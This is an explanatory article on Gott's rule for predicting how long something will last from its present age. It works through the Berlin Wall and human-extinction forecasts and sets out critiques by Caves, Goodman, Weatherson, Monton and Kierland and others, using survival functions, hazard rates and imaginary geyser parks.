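# Objections to Gott's Rule for Predicting How Long Something Will Last

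## Gott's rule and the argument for it

Gott's rule is a formula for estimating how much longer something will last from its age alone. J. Richard Gott, an astrophysicist at Princeton University, first used the reasoning behind his rule when he visited the Berlin Wall as a tourist in the summer of 1969. The Wall was then eight years old, and he wondered how long it would stand. He had no special knowledge of relations between East and West, so, as he recounted in *A grim reckoning* (1997), he reasoned from the timing of his visit. He was there on holiday and had not timed his trip to see the Wall go up or come down.

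If the visit fell at a random moment in the Wall's life, it had a 50% chance of falling in the middle half of that life. At the start of the middle half, one quarter of the Wall's life has passed and three quarters remain, so its future is three times as long as its past. At the end, three quarters have passed and one quarter remains, so its future is a third as long as its past. Gott therefore told a friend that the Wall had a 50% chance of standing for between 2⅔ and 24 more years. It came down in November 1989, twenty years after the visit.

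Gott (1993) eventually set out the logic in the journal *Nature*, in *Implications of the Copernican Principle for Our Future Prospects*, and applied it to Stonehenge, the Soviet Union, the human spaceflight programme, *Nature* itself and the human species. The rule is attractive because it requires no records of how long similar things have lasted and no theory of what keeps this one going, and much of the criticism starts from the same fact.

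The physicist Carlton Caves objected in *Predicting Future Duration from Present Age* (2000) that Gott substitutes one universal formula for gathering and weighing information about the thing itself. In a 2008 paper with the same title, Caves concluded that both of the usual derivations fail and that the rule suits only processes with no identifiable time scale. The philosopher Nick Bostrom also rejects the argument in *Anthropic Bias* (2002), objecting that it leaves out whatever people already know about the process. Monton and Kierland, in *How to Predict Future Duration from Present Age* (2006), find fault with some of Gott's details but defend his central idea that, in many circumstances, a greater age makes a longer future more likely.

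### The delta-t argument

Gott calls his derivation the delta-t argument. It rests on the Copernican principle, the supposition that one's own location is unlikely to be special. The principle is named after Copernicus, who moved the Earth out of the centre of the universe, and it has a good record in astronomy. When Edwin Hubble saw about the same number of galaxies receding in every direction, our own galaxy seemed to sit at the centre of an explosion. Cosmologists concluded instead that the universe must look that way from every galaxy. Gott defends the principle on the grounds that few places are special and many are ordinary, so an observer probably occupies an ordinary one. He then extends it from places to times with the temporal Copernican principle, the assumption that we do not observe a process at a special moment in its life.

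The derivation uses three quantities. The present age, t_p, is the time from the start of the process to the moment of observation. The future duration, t_f, is the time from the observation to the end. The total duration, T, is t_p + t_f. *Longevity of the Human Spaceflight Program* (Gott 2007) defines the end as the moment when the thing ceases to exist or when nobody remains to observe it, whichever comes first.

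If the moment of observation is not special, it is equally likely to fall anywhere between start and end. The fraction of the process that has already passed, t_p/T, is then a random number spread evenly between 0 and 1. It has a 10% chance of lying below 0.1, a 50% chance of lying between 0.25 and 0.75, and in general, for any two fractions a and b with a smaller than b:

P(a < t_p/T < b) = b − a

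Now turn the inequality round. To say that t_p/T is less than b is to say that T is greater than t_p/b, and to say that t_p/T is greater than a is to say that T is less than t_p/a. Subtracting the present age from each side leaves limits on the future duration:

(1/b − 1) × t_p < t_f < (1/a − 1) × t_p, with probability b − a

With a = 1/4 and b = 3/4 the two multipliers are 1/3 and 3, the ones Gott used in Berlin.

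The algebra is correct, but the argument also depends on applying a probability from one case to another. The 50% comes from the even spread, which describes a process of fixed total duration that an observer might encounter at any age. Gott applies it to the limits on t_f, which describe a process of fixed age, eight years for the Wall, whose total duration is unknown. Caves argues that probability theory does not justify this step, and much of the later dispute is about it.

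The most compact form of the rule gives the chance that a process will last at least Y times its present age again. For that to happen, T must be at least (1 + Y) times t_p, which means that the observation fell within the first 1/(1 + Y) of the process. The even spread gives that event a probability equal to its length:

P(t_f ≥ Y × t_p) = 1/(1 + Y)

Setting Y to 1 gives a probability of 1/2, so a process has an even chance of lasting at least as long again as it has so far. It has a one in ten chance of lasting at least nine times as long again. The present age is thus the median forecast of the future duration, and as Bostrom notes, someone who uses it as a single best guess will guess too high half the time and too low the other half. The rule gives no usable average, because very long futures keep enough probability to make the average future duration infinite.

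The formula does not depend on T. Caves shows why with a diagram that groups all possible cases by their total duration. In every group, a fraction 1/(1 + Y) of the cases still have at least Y times their present age to run. This fraction is the same for things that last ten days as for things that last ten centuries, so Gott does not need figures on how long things of a given kind usually last.

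### The factors 1/39 and 39

In the *Nature* paper Gott moved from the 50% level to 95%, which he regarded as the more standard scientific criterion. The middle 95% of a process leaves out the first and last 2.5%, or one fortieth at each end. Suppose forty people visit a wall, one in each fortieth of its existence. When the first person visits, the wall will last more than 39 times its present age. When the last person visits, it has less than 1/39 of its present age left. For the other 38 visitors, who make up 95% of the forty, the wall's remaining life lies between those limits. The compact formula gives the same answer. The chance of lasting at least another 1/39 of the present age is 39/40, the chance of lasting at least another 39 times the present age is 1/40, and the difference is 0.95.

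At any confidence level f, the multipliers for the central interval run from (1 − f)/(1 + f) to (1 + f)/(1 − f).

| Confidence | Future duration as a multiple of present age | Berlin Wall, aged 8 in 1969 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1/3 to 3 | 2⅔ to 24 years |
| 80% | 1/9 to 9 | 11 months to 72 years |
| 90% | 1/19 to 19 | 5 months to 152 years |
| 95% | 1/39 to 39 | 2½ months to 312 years |

The upper limit of the 95% interval is 1,521 times the lower limit. A forecast that a wall will stand for between ten weeks and three centuries would be of little use to a city planner. But the rule also implies much sharper statements, because the compact formula assigns a probability to every possible future duration. For example, it gives something an even chance of lasting at least as long again as it already has. Critics who look for counterexamples tend to target these sharper statements rather than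 the wide interval.

Because the multipliers are the same for everything, the forecasts scale with age. Gott also first saw Stonehenge in 1969, and put its age at about 3,868 years. The formula gives it a 95% chance of lasting between 99 and about 151,000 more years. *Nature* had been publishing for 123 years in 1993, so its range was 3.15 to roughly 4,800 more years.

### The prediction for the human species

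The rule got most of its attention from Gott's forecast for *Homo sapiens*. Gott took the age of the species to be about 200,000 years. He divided this by 39 for the lower limit and multiplied it by 39 for the upper, predicting with 95% confidence that humanity will last at least another 5,100 years or so but less than another 7.8 million.

Gott defends using the rule here because he sees nothing better, since nobody has records of how long other intelligent species last. Adding humanity's past to the forecast gives a total duration of between 205,000 and 8 million years. In support, Gott compares this with the 1.6 million years of *Homo erectus*, the 300,000 years of the Neanderthals and an average of 2 million years for mammal species. He calls the similarity sobering, since his estimate does not assume that humans are typical mammals. But the check is weak, because the top of the predicted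 range is 39 times the bottom, and a range that wide around an age of 200,000 years would include a great many species.

People often confuse this prediction with the doomsday argument of the physicist Brandon Carter and the philosopher John Leslie. The doomsday argument starts from a person's prior, the probabilities they already give to early and late extinction, and shifts it towards early extinction. Gott's argument doesn't use a personal prior, and Monton and Kierland point out that it can therefore make a pessimist more hopeful. Someone who thought intelligent life had almost no chance of lasting more than a million years would have to raise that estimate.

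### Priors, survival and hazard

A few ideas from probability theory recur in every dispute about the rule, and a small example can introduce them. Suppose a landlord lets a shop on leases of one, two, three or four months. Tenants choose each length equally often, and every tenant stays to the end of the lease. A new tenant moves in.

Before anyone learns more, each of the four total durations has a probability of 1/4. These probabilities are the prior. A prior over a process's total duration is called a duration distribution, written w(T).

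The survival function gives the probability that the process lasts beyond a given age. Three of the four leases last beyond one month, so the probability at one month is 3/4. It falls to 1/2 at two months, 1/4 at three months, and zero at four months.

Now a neighbour who watched the tenant move in reports that the shop is still trading after two months. To revise the prior using Bayes's theorem, we multiply the probability of each total duration by the chance of getting this report if that duration were the true one, then rescale the results to sum to one. The report could not be true of a one-month or two-month lease, so the probabilities of those durations drop to zero. It is certain to be true of the longer leases, so they remain equally probable, now at 1/2 each. These revised probabilities are called the posterior.

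The hazard rate is the chance per unit of time that a process ends now, given that it has lasted until now. At the end of the first month, the shop has a 1/4 chance of closing. If it stays open, three equally likely closing dates remain, so its chance of closing at the end of the second month is 1/3. If it is still open after that, the chance is 1/2 at the end of the third month, and a shop that lasts to the end of the fourth is certain to close then. The shop's hazard rate rises with age, as it does for people in later life. An excited atom has a constant hazard rate, so knowing how long it has already been excited does not help anyone predict when it will decay.

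In continuous time, the hazard rate at a given age is the probability density of ending at that age divided by the survival function, which is the probability of lasting that long. Caves, who calls the hazard rate the death rate, notes that it determines the survival function and vice versa. Anyone who uses Gott's rule is therefore stating a hazard rate at every age, because the rule gives a survival function.

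### The hazard rate under Gott's rule

Take a process of present age t_p and ask for the chance that it reaches some greater age t. Reaching t means lasting another t − t_p, so Y is t/t_p − 1, and the formula 1/(1 + Y) becomes t_p/t. That is the survival function from now on. The chance of ending in a short stretch of time around age t is the rate at which t_p/t falls, which is t_p/t². Dividing the density by the survival function gives the hazard rate:

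(t_p/t²) ÷ (t_p/t) = 1/t

Under Gott's rule, anything that has reached age t has a hazard rate of 1/t, whatever it is. Its age when someone first observed it doesn't affect the rate, because that age cancels out of the calculation.

That meant a hazard rate of 1/8 per year for the Berlin Wall in 1969. The rate falls slightly during the year, so the chance of the Wall coming down within the next twelve months is 1/9. When the Wall came down at the age of 28, its hazard rate would have been 1/28 per year. If the human species is 200,000 years old, the rule gives it a chance of extinction of about one in 200,000 per year.

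It counts in the rule's favour that someone who applies it repeatedly to the same process will not contradict earlier forecasts. In 1969 the rule gave the Wall a 1/2 chance of reaching the age of 16 and a 1/4 chance of reaching 32. A visitor who returned in 1977 and found it standing could update the old forecast, which raises the chance of reaching 32 from 1/4 to 1/2, or apply the rule afresh to a 16-year-old wall, which also gives 1/2. Monton and Kierland find the same agreement using an imaginary geyser.

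Under Gott's rule, the hazard rate halves each time the age doubles, so half of all things that reach one year should reach two, half of those should reach four, and so on without limit. Many things do not follow this pattern, including people, atoms and shops on short leases. Anyone who uses the rule assumes that the process in question does follow it, or at least that nobody has reason to think otherwise.

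### What a user of the rule has to decide

The formula takes one number and gives back a probability, which makes it look as if there were nothing to decide. In practice a user makes a series of choices, and each of the main objections bears on one of them:

1. Which process to measure, when it started and what would count as its end. The clock matters as well, since time can run in years or in something else, such as human births.
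2. Whether the moment of observation can pass for a random one, or whether something about the start or end of the process brought the observer there.
3. What to do with the age after learning it. The user can go on treating the elapsed fraction as evenly spread, or can use the age only to rule out shorter total durations, as with the shop.
4. Which prior to adopt. Gott came to accept a Bayesian derivation of his rule, and it works only with one particular duration distribution.
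5. How much weight to give to other information, such as records of similar things or knowledge of what might bring this one to an end.
6. How far to trust the answer, given how the rule has done in tests and whether things of this kind do become safer as they age.

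## Choosing the process, the starting date and the moment of observation

Even the Berlin Wall has more than one possible starting date, although everyone agrees when it went up. East Germany began building it in August 1961, eight years before Gott's visit, but it followed a border dating from 1945, when the Allies divided Berlin into sectors. That division was 24 years old when he visited. Someone who expects the Wall and the sectors to end together, because only a settlement between East and West could remove either, could use an age of 8 or 24 years to predict the same ending.

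If age is counted from the building of the Wall, eight more years equals the present age, so the chance of lasting that long is 1/2 and the chance of an earlier end is also 1/2. If age is counted from the creation of the sectors, eight years is only a third of the present age, so the chance of lasting that long is 1/(1 + 1/3), or 3/4, and the chance of an earlier end is 1/4. The founding of the East German state in 1949 is another possible starting date.

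| Process | Age in 1969 | Chance of an end within 8 years | Chance of an end within 24 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Wall | 8 | 50% | 75% |
| The East German state | 20 | 29% | 55% |
| Berlin's division into sectors | 24 | 25% | 50% |

In the event, all three ended within a year of one another, in 1989 and 1990.

Someone who accepts the top and bottom rows of the table, but still expects the Wall and the sectors to end together, will accept a pair of bets that loses money if they do. Given the Wall's age, 50 marks is a fair price to pay for a ticket that pays 100 if the Wall goes by 1977. Given the sectors' age, 25 marks is a fair price at which to sell the same kind of ticket on the sectors. If the two end together, the payouts cancel and the person loses 25 marks, whether or not the end comes by 1977.

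The reference-class objection concerns the set from which someone treats a case as a random draw, called the reference class. In Gott's argument, this set consists of the moments in the life of a process. Choosing the process and its starting date therefore determines the reference class, and the rule doesn't help with that choice.

In 1993, as Gott recounts, the mathematicians Peter Landsberg, Jeff Dewynne and Colin Please applied his rule to Britain's Conservative government, using the 14 years the party had held office. They could equally have used John Major's time as prime minister, which was less than three years. A general election ended both the government and Major's premiership about three and a half years later. The rule gives a 1/5 chance of an end within that time if it is applied to the party's years in office, and a chance of more than 1/2 if it is applied to Major's.

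The forecast for humanity has the same weakness. *Homo sapiens* is the only surviving species of the genus *Homo*, which is roughly 2.5 million years old, so one extinction would end both. Gott's rule puts the chance of that extinction within the next 200,000 years at 50% if we use the age of the species, but at about 7% if we use the age of the genus. Human activities can be just as hard to date. For human spaceflight, Gott counts only the time during which people are flying, so his upper limit of 1,248 years excludes any idle periods. Historians can also date the founding of a field such as artificial intelligence in several ways.

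### The two plays

A defender of the rule can reply that the Wall might fall while the sectors remain. The probabilities 1/2 and 1/4 are then compatible, and the difference between them is the chance that by 1977 the Wall has gone and the sectors have not. The philosopher Brian Weatherson (2007), in *Against the Copernicans*, found a contradiction that this reply does not resolve.

Suppose two plays, A and B, have been running for 30 weeks and 10 weeks. The rule gives A a 3/4 chance of still running ten weeks from now, and B a 1/2 chance. The process of both plays running at once began when B opened, so it is also 10 weeks old, and the rule gives it a 1/2 chance too. Since B is then exactly as likely to be running as both plays together, anyone who accepts these figures must be certain that if B is still open in ten weeks, A will be too, which is absurd because A could close tomorrow and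 B could keep running.

In the discussion under Weatherson's post, one reader argued that a person who sees both plays running has not arrived at a random moment in A's run, because nobody could have seen both before B opened. Another replied that this would disqualify every observation, since something else has always started in the meantime. He blamed the combined process instead, and the arithmetic supports him. If the plays close independently, the chance that both are running in ten weeks is 3/4 × 1/2, or 3/8. Hazard rates show the same problem. Under the rule, A's hazard rate is 1/30 per week and B's is 1/10. Because the pair ends when either play closes, its rate should be the sum, 2/15, but the rule gives only 1/10.

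So the rule cannot hold for every process that someone can define, and a user needs a reason to prefer one process to another. That reason would naturally come from a view about what keeps the thing going. If a stand-off between the occupying powers sustained both the Wall and the sectors, it may be better to count from the creation of the sectors, which came first. But deciding whether it did requires a judgement about East-West relations, a subject on which Gott said he had no special knowledge.

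### Years, cubed years and births

After settling the process and its start, the user still has to choose a unit. Steven Goodman, a biostatistician at Johns Hopkins University, attacked the rule on this ground in a letter in *Nature* in 1994. He argued that Gott was relying on the principle of indifference, which lets someone who knows nothing about a set of possibilities give them equal probabilities. Gott does this when he gives 2.5% to each fortieth of a lifetime. Goodman complained that the principle turns complete ignorance into precise probabilities and can justify almost any answer.

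His example was *Nature* itself, then 123 years old by Gott's count. Someone who knows nothing about how long the journal will last knows equally little about the cube of that time. Goodman therefore applied the factors 1/39 and 39 to the cubes and then took cube roots, which changes the factors to about 1/3.4 and 3.4. This narrows the forecast from 3–4,800 more years to roughly 36–417. (The letter gives 42 to 483, which does not follow from an age of 123.) He added that a high enough power would let one be 95% sure that the future will last exactly as long as the past.

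Goodman's example is flawed because the cube of the past and the cube of the future do not add up to the cube of the total, so it does not simply replace one time scale with another. A true change of scale would cube the journal's age at every moment and treat the moment of observation as random on the cubed scale. This gives a range of about 1 to 298 more years and lowers the chance of lasting at least as long again from 1/2 to 1/8. The objection still holds after this correction, because the answer still depends on the scale.

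According to Elliott Sober's *An Empirical Critique of Two Versions of the Doomsday Argument*, Gott argued in a reply, also published in *Nature* in 1994, that some versions of the principle of indifference are sound and that his Copernican principle is one of them. The reply leaves open how to tell a sound version from an unsound one.

A tourist can choose between the scales by considering how visitors arrive. On the cubed scale, only one visit in eight would fall in the first half of a wall's life. That would make sense if tourists stayed away until the wall was old, but nobody has reason to believe that they do. If visitors arrive at a steady rate, their visits are spread evenly over years, not cubed years. Sober says more generally that we should compare something to a random draw only if a real chance process produced it.

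For the human species, counting births is a plausible alternative to counting years. John Leslie, who defends the doomsday argument, put the number of people born so far at about 60 billion. Gott's factors then give a 95% chance that between 1.5 billion and 2,340 billion more people will be born. A steady population of ten billion with a life expectancy of 80 has about 125 million births a year. At that rate, those births would take between about 12 and 18,700 years, whereas Gott's own range, based on years, is 5,100 to 7.8 million years. The chance that humanity lasts more than another 18,700 years is 2.5% when the rule is applied to births and 91% when it is applied to years.

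Gott used both years and births as units in the same article. He forecast extinction in years, but he counted births when he put the chance of humans colonising the whole Galaxy at one in a billion. Colonisation would multiply the population about a billion times, which would put people alive today among the first billionth of all humans. As Sober notes, assuming a random position in years agrees with assuming a random position among births only if births are evenly spread over the life of the species, and they are not, since recent centuries have had far more births than early ones. A person wondering about their own place in history may find births the more natural unit, while a visitor from outside would find years more natural. But no chance process assigned people their places in human history, so neither unit has the support that years have when tourists arrive at a steady rate.

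### Applying the rule to itself

Landsberg and Dewynne returned to *Nature* in October 1997 with a different challenge, applying the doomsday argument to its own survival. In their view it is a theory like those of physics, and experience shows that every theory in physics eventually needs correction. The period in which it remains unrefuted is therefore a process with a beginning and an end, which makes it a candidate for Gott's rule.

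Gott's paper was then about 4.4 years old. Under the rule, it had a 95% chance of being refuted within the next 84 years, and a chance of less than one in a thousand of surviving for another 5,100 years, the lower limit of Gott's forecast for humanity. So someone who trusts the rule should expect it to be refuted long before humans go extinct. Landsberg and Dewynne regarded this as a paradox. Monton and Roush (2001), in *Gott's Doomsday Argument*, went further and called the argument self-refuting, although Monton added a note in 2005 saying he had come to think Gott was mostly right.

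The result is awkward for Gott but not a paradox. The calculation confuses people's acceptance of the argument with the argument's validity. Acceptance has an age, but people can abandon a sound argument, so the end of acceptance would not show that the argument was wrong. Validity has no age, because if Gott's reasoning is sound now, it was sound before he thought of it, and no one will ever correctly refute it. Moreover, anyone who rejects the rule because it forecasts its own rejection loses the reason for expecting that rejection. The challenge does support the smaller point that a person who is unsure of a method should not take its 95% at face value.

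The timing is also a problem, because critics respond to a paper when it is new, which is not a random moment in its life. *Nature* published Gott's paper on 27 May 1993, and within ten days a digest of physics news ran an item headed *The Copernican Principle*, joking that readers should hurry to use the principle while it lasted.

### Why the moment of observation matters

Gott recognises this limit. He warns that guests at a friend's wedding should not use the rule to forecast the marriage, because they are there "precisely to witness its beginning". One minute after the vows, the rule would give the couple an even chance of parting within the next minute. He also rules out forecasts for the Universe, because intelligent observers appeared only long after the Big Bang and could not have seen the Universe's early stages.

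The same mistake is possible near the end of a thing's life. The Berlin Wall was 28 years old in November 1989, so a reporter who went there to cover its opening and applied the rule would have given it an even chance of standing until 2017.

Both mistakes involve an observation selection effect, a bias that arises when the way we came to observe something limits what we could have observed. Monton and Kierland compare it to fishing with a net that lets small fish escape, so that catching only big fish is no evidence that the pond holds only big ones.

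They explore the effect using an imaginary park full of geysers. Visitors know that all the geysers spout for the same length of time, either one hour or much longer, say 100 years. Before looking at any geyser, a visitor gives each possibility a probability of 1/2. A tour bus then takes the visitor to a geyser to see it start. After ten minutes the geyser is still spouting, and the bus leaves.

Bayes's theorem shows how much the visitor has learned. With w(T) as the prior, it gives:

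P(T | observation) ∝ P(observation | T) × w(T)

Here ∝ means "is proportional to". The visitor on the tour would have seen ten minutes of spouting whether the geyser lasted one hour or 100 years. The chance of the observation is 1 in both cases, so the probabilities stay at 1/2 each. The visitor is in the same position as the neighbour who watched the shop tenant move in. If some geysers lasted only five minutes, the visit would rule those out, but it would not change the relative probabilities of the remaining durations.

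Now suppose that the bus passes a geyser partway through its life, and a sign shows that it has been spouting for between nine and ten minutes. If the bus is equally likely to pass at any minute of the geyser's life, the chance of seeing that reading is 1 in 60 for a one-hour geyser and about 1 in 53 million for a 100-year geyser. If the two durations were equally likely beforehand, the odds are now almost 900,000 to 1 in favour of one hour. In general, the chance of observing a process of duration T at one particular age, given a random moment within its life, is proportional to 1/T. This factor favours short durations, and it is absent when someone brings the visitor to see the start.

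The result for the passing bus is so strong only because the calculation starts from a geyser that is already spouting. Caves objects to that starting point because a bus passing at random is also much more likely to find a long-lasting geyser in progress. His objection does not affect the tour bus, where the visitor learns nothing from the age either way.

### Special moments that do no harm

An observer can arrive at a special moment without breaking the rule's conditions. In another of Monton and Kierland's examples, a park ranger takes the visitor to a geyser that is about to shoot purple liquid, which it does exactly once while it spouts. A sign shows how long the geyser has been spouting. Monton and Kierland hold that the rule applies here if it applies to the park's geysers at all, even though the visitor has come to see a unique event.

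Their reason is that the visitor does not know whether geysers turn purple early or late. If the purple phase is equally likely to come at any point, the chance that it comes at a particular age is proportional to 1/T, as it was for the passing bus. The moment is special but not temporally special, meaning that it does not favour any part of the geyser's life.

The forecast's reliability depends on when geysers turn purple. If every geyser in the park turned purple ten minutes after starting, the sign would read ten minutes whatever the total duration, and the visitor would learn no more than the tourist on the bus did. If geysers turned purple just before they stopped, the visitor could tell from the colour that the eruption was about to end. Monton and Kierland's visitor doesn't know whether either is true and treats the purple phase as equally likely to come at any point in the eruption.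 This relies on the principle of indifference in a way that Goodman would reject. Someone who disagrees with Goodman can accept the forecast, but should give it up on learning anything about when geysers turn purple.

### A test for the moment

These cases suggest asking, before using the rule, whether the question could as easily have come up at any other age of the process. That depends on what prompted it. Gott went to Berlin in the summer after he graduated from Harvard, and the date of his graduation had nothing to do with the Wall. He also invited readers of *New Scientist* to forecast the future of their relationship, employer or country, on the grounds that the arrival of that week's issue had no connection with the history of any of them. Both the trip and the magazine were good prompts, but a wedding invitation or a news report of a crisis is a bad one, because its timing depends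 on the age or condition of the process.

New products usually fail the test, since their newness is often why someone asks how long they will last. In July 2007, Weatherson mocked the rule by applying it to the iPhone, which had been on sale for about three weeks and so, by the rule, had only an even chance of lasting three more. When a reader objected that the moment was special, he partly agreed about the iPhone. But he replied that if everything he knew about his examples counted as special, he would know something special about practically everything, and the rule would be useless. The test, however, concerns only how the observer came to observe the process at that age. A process can pass it even if the observer has other good reasons to reject the forecast, such as knowledge of how long similar things last.

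Gott's rule is hard to apply to the human species because, for most of the past 200,000 years, nobody could have asked his question. Nobody knew how old the species was or had the mathematics of probability. If only people able to ask the question count as observers, they appeared very late in the species' history so far. Gott excludes the Universe for a similar reason, since intelligent observers appeared late in its history. He can avoid the comparison by counting every human being as an observer. But most humans so far have lived in the last ten thousand years or so, which is only about a twentieth of the species' past. A randomly chosen human is therefore not equally likely to have lived in any given year, so the rule no longer justifies a forecast in years.

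## What changes once the age is known: the Caves critique

Caves accepts that Gott visited the Berlin Wall at a random moment, but he still rejects the forecast. He thinks Gott's reasoning about the quarters of the Wall's life would have been faultless if Gott had not known when the Wall went up. Once a tourist knows that a wall is eight years old, the random timing of the visit has no further bearing on how long the wall will last.

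Caves made this case mainly in formulas in his 2000 paper. He made it again in 2008 with diagrams, because he thought people who cited the first paper had missed its argument. The diagrams show an ensemble, an imagined collection of many instances of the same kind of process.

### The rule across all ages

Caves builds his ensemble in two steps. He first lets processes begin at any time, with every starting time equally likely, and draws each one's total duration from the distribution w(T), independently of when it starts. These assumptions express his version of the temporal Copernican principle, that shifting the whole process earlier or later relative to the observer leaves the probabilities unchanged. He then keeps only the processes that are in progress when the observer looks.

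Suppose that in Monton and Kierland's geyser park, two geysers have started every year for centuries, one that spouts for exactly 10 years and one that spouts for exactly 100. A visitor today finds ten of the 10-year geysers spouting, with ages spread evenly between 0 and 10 years, and a hundred of the 100-year geysers, with ages spread evenly between 0 and 100.

Gott's rule is correct for these 110 geysers taken together. Five of the ten and fifty of the hundred are in the first half of their lives, so half of all the geysers will last at least as long again as they already have. One in twenty of each kind is in the first twentieth of its life, so one in twenty overall will last at least another 19 times its present age. The same would hold for any other mix of durations, because the fraction 1/(1 + Y) does not depend on T.

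A visitor who comes across a spouting geyser with no sign can therefore trust the rule, but learns only that the geyser is as likely to be in the first half of its life as in the second. Without an age, nobody can turn that into a number of years. Caves calls the result trivial. The rule also holds for every w(T), which he sees as a warning, because a statement true of any mix of durations contains no information about how long things last.

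### The rule at one age

When the visitor reads an age on a sign, only geysers of that age matter. Sorting the 110 by age shows how different the groups are:

| Present age | Geysers spouting | Number that will last at least as long again | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 5 years | 10 | 10 | 100% |
| 5 to 10 years | 10 | 5 | 50% |
| 10 to 50 years | 40 | 40 | 100% |
| 50 to 100 years | 50 | 0 | 0% |
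| All ages | 110 | 55 | 50% |

The park has one 5-year-old geyser of each kind. The 10-year geyser has 5 years left and the 100-year geyser has 95, so the chance of 95 more years is 50%. The rule gives a chance of 1/20, or 5%, because 95 years is 19 times the present age. At age 20, every 10-year geyser has stopped, so a geyser that is still spouting is certain to last another 80 years. The rule gives those 80 years, four times the present age, a chance of 1/5, or 20%. At age 60, the rule's estimate is too high. It gives an even chance of reaching 120, but no geyser lasts more than 100 years. The errors cancel across the whole park, so the rule is right on average, but that doesn't help a visitor who knows the age of a particular geyser.

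The correct probability comes from the survival function, S(t):

P(t_f ≥ Y × t_p, given t_p) = S((1 + Y) × t_p) / S(t_p)

The formula gives the share of processes reaching the present age that go on to reach 1 + Y times that age. In the park, S is 1 up to 10 years, 1/2 from 10 to 100 years, and zero afterwards. A geyser aged 5 therefore has a chance of 1/2 divided by 1, or 1/2, of reaching 100. For a geyser aged 20, the chance is 1/2 divided by 1/2, or 1.

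This is the same calculation as for the shop on a short lease, and it doesn't use the random timing of the visit. Caves argues that w(T) already includes everything a person believes about how much longer a five-year-old geyser will last, so learning that a geyser has reached five gives no reason to change them. The ratio equals 1/(1 + Y) at every age only if S(t) falls in proportion to 1/t.

### Coverage and probability

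An interval can contain the true value as often as it should and still be a poor guide in a particular case. The share of cases in which it contains the true value is called its coverage. Gott's 50% interval for future duration runs from a third of the present age to three times the present age. Its coverage in the park is exactly 50%, because it contains the true future duration whenever a geyser is in the middle half of its life. This is true of the 10-year geysers aged between 2.5 and 7.5 and the 100-year geysers aged between 25 and 75, which together make up 55 of the 110.

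The probability that the interval is right changes once we know the age on the sign. Every geyser aged 20 has 80 years left, but the interval runs from 6⅔ to 60 years, so it is always wrong. At age 30, the interval runs from 10 to 90 years and is always right, because every geyser of that age has 70 years left. Anyone who knew how long the park's geysers last could make money at both ages from a person who offered even odds.

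Gott writes of confidence levels, which is how statisticians usually talk about coverage, so someone might defend him by saying that he claims only coverage. A person who applied his interval to everything they came across at random moments would be right about as often as he promises. But he gave his friend in Berlin a probability for a wall of known age, and good coverage across all ages does not justify that.

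Caves imagines a baseball fan who announces during a game that half the people present are in the first half of their lives. Nobody would care. The fan then tells the parents of a one-month-old that their baby has a 2.5% chance of dying before tomorrow's game, and tells a 60-year-old man that he has an even chance of living to 120. These forecasts follow from the rule as directly as Gott's forecast for the Berlin Wall, but here the listeners know enough about human lifespans to see that they are absurd.

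### Length bias

The formula for a known age may seem to be missing the factor 1/T that appeared when the tour bus passed a geyser at random. A 10-year geyser spends a tenth of its life in its sixth year and a 100-year geyser only a hundredth, so finding a geyser in its sixth year looks like strong evidence that it is one of the short-lived kind.

An equal and opposite effect cancels it. Length bias is the tendency of a randomly timed look to find long-lasting processes in progress more often than short ones. The two kinds of geyser start equally often, but a visitor finds them spouting in the ratio 1 to 10. In general, once an observer knows only that a process is in progress, the probabilities for its total duration become:

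P(T, given in progress) = T × w(T) / mean duration

The mean duration in the park is 55 years. The formula gives 10 × ½ ÷ 55, or 1/11, for the short kind and 100 × ½ ÷ 55, or 10/11, for the long kind. The age on the sign then reverses the shift:

| | 10-year geyser | 100-year geyser |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all geysers that ever start | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Share of geysers now spouting | 1/11 | 10/11 |
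| Chance that a spouting geyser is in its sixth year | 1/10 | 1/100 |
| Product of the last two rows | 1/110 | 1/110 |

The products are equal because every geyser has exactly one sixth year. A visitor who comes at a random moment in the park's history is equally likely to arrive during the sixth year of a short-lived geyser or a long-lived one. After reading the sign, the visitor again assigns a probability of 1/2 to each kind.

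Economists run into length bias when they study unemployment by asking people who are out of work how long they have been looking. People with long spells are more likely to be unemployed on the day of the survey, and nobody yet knows when the spells of those surveyed will end. According to Crooked Timber's *Towards a survival analysis for the Copernicans* (2007), working out the full pattern of durations from these unfinished spells is technically tricky but raises no logical difficulty. It requires assumptions about entry rates, meaning how many people lost their jobs and when. After a wave of redundancies, for example, most spells in progress will be short because they have just begun.

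Omitting the factor T is the charge that Caves brings against the Bayesian derivation of Gott's rule. P. Buch set out that derivation in a letter in *Nature* in 1994, and Gott endorsed it in his reply. It starts with w(T), multiplies by 1/T for the chance of finding the process at its observed age, and rescales. With the park's true proportions, this makes a geyser aged 5 ten times as likely to be short as long, so its chance of lasting another 95 years comes out at 1/11 when it should be 1/2. (Gott's own figure of 5% is lower still, because he also replaces the park's true proportions with a general-purpose prior.)

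Caves traces the error in Buch's derivation to combining a prior that is right only before anyone observes the process with an age distribution that is right only after someone finds it in progress. Before the observation, the correct prior is w(T), but the age is not uniformly distributed between 0 and T, because the observation may come before the process starts or after it ends. Once someone has found the process in progress, the age is uniformly distributed over that range, but the prior must include the factor T.

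The physicist Ken Olum (2000) makes the same correction in *The doomsday argument and the number of possible observers*. He calls T the anthropic factor and, unlike Caves, credits Buch's letter with pointing it out. He checks the factor against radioactive nuclei. Physicists know that the probability density of their durations falls as e^(−T/τ), where τ is the mean lifetime. If someone found a nucleus in the laboratory and traced its history back to its creation, multiplying by 1/T alone would change the distribution to (1/T) × e^(−T/τ), which makes an early decay too likely. Including the factor T restores the known law for all durations beyond the present age. Because nuclei do not wear out, there is little doubt about which calculation is right.

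### Are the counterexamples unfair?

Defenders of the rule often reply that its critics get absurd results by picking unusual ages. The rule assumes that the case was drawn at random, and a person drawn at random from the crowd at a baseball game would hardly ever be a one-month-old baby. Gott gave a similar reply when Caves offered to bet on the deaths of the oldest dogs in a sample of 24. The New York Times reported in 2000 that Gott thought his formula would apply to the survival of all 24 dogs, but that Caves had selected his sample unfairly.

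The reply is correct about coverage. Anyone who looks only at geysers over 50 years old will find that they never last as long again as they already have, but that does not refute a claim about geysers of all ages. Gott's published forecasts, however, are about single things of known age. Caves complains that Gott makes predictions for individual cases and then wants to bet only on the whole collection.

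The reply also relies on some knowledge of how long people live. A random draw can produce a one-month-old, and only that knowledge gives a reason to call the age unusual. Someone who has it can make a better forecast than the rule does. The critics have chosen extreme ages because the error is easiest to see there, but it also occurs at other ages. In the park, a geyser aged 20 is neither very young nor very old compared with its neighbours.

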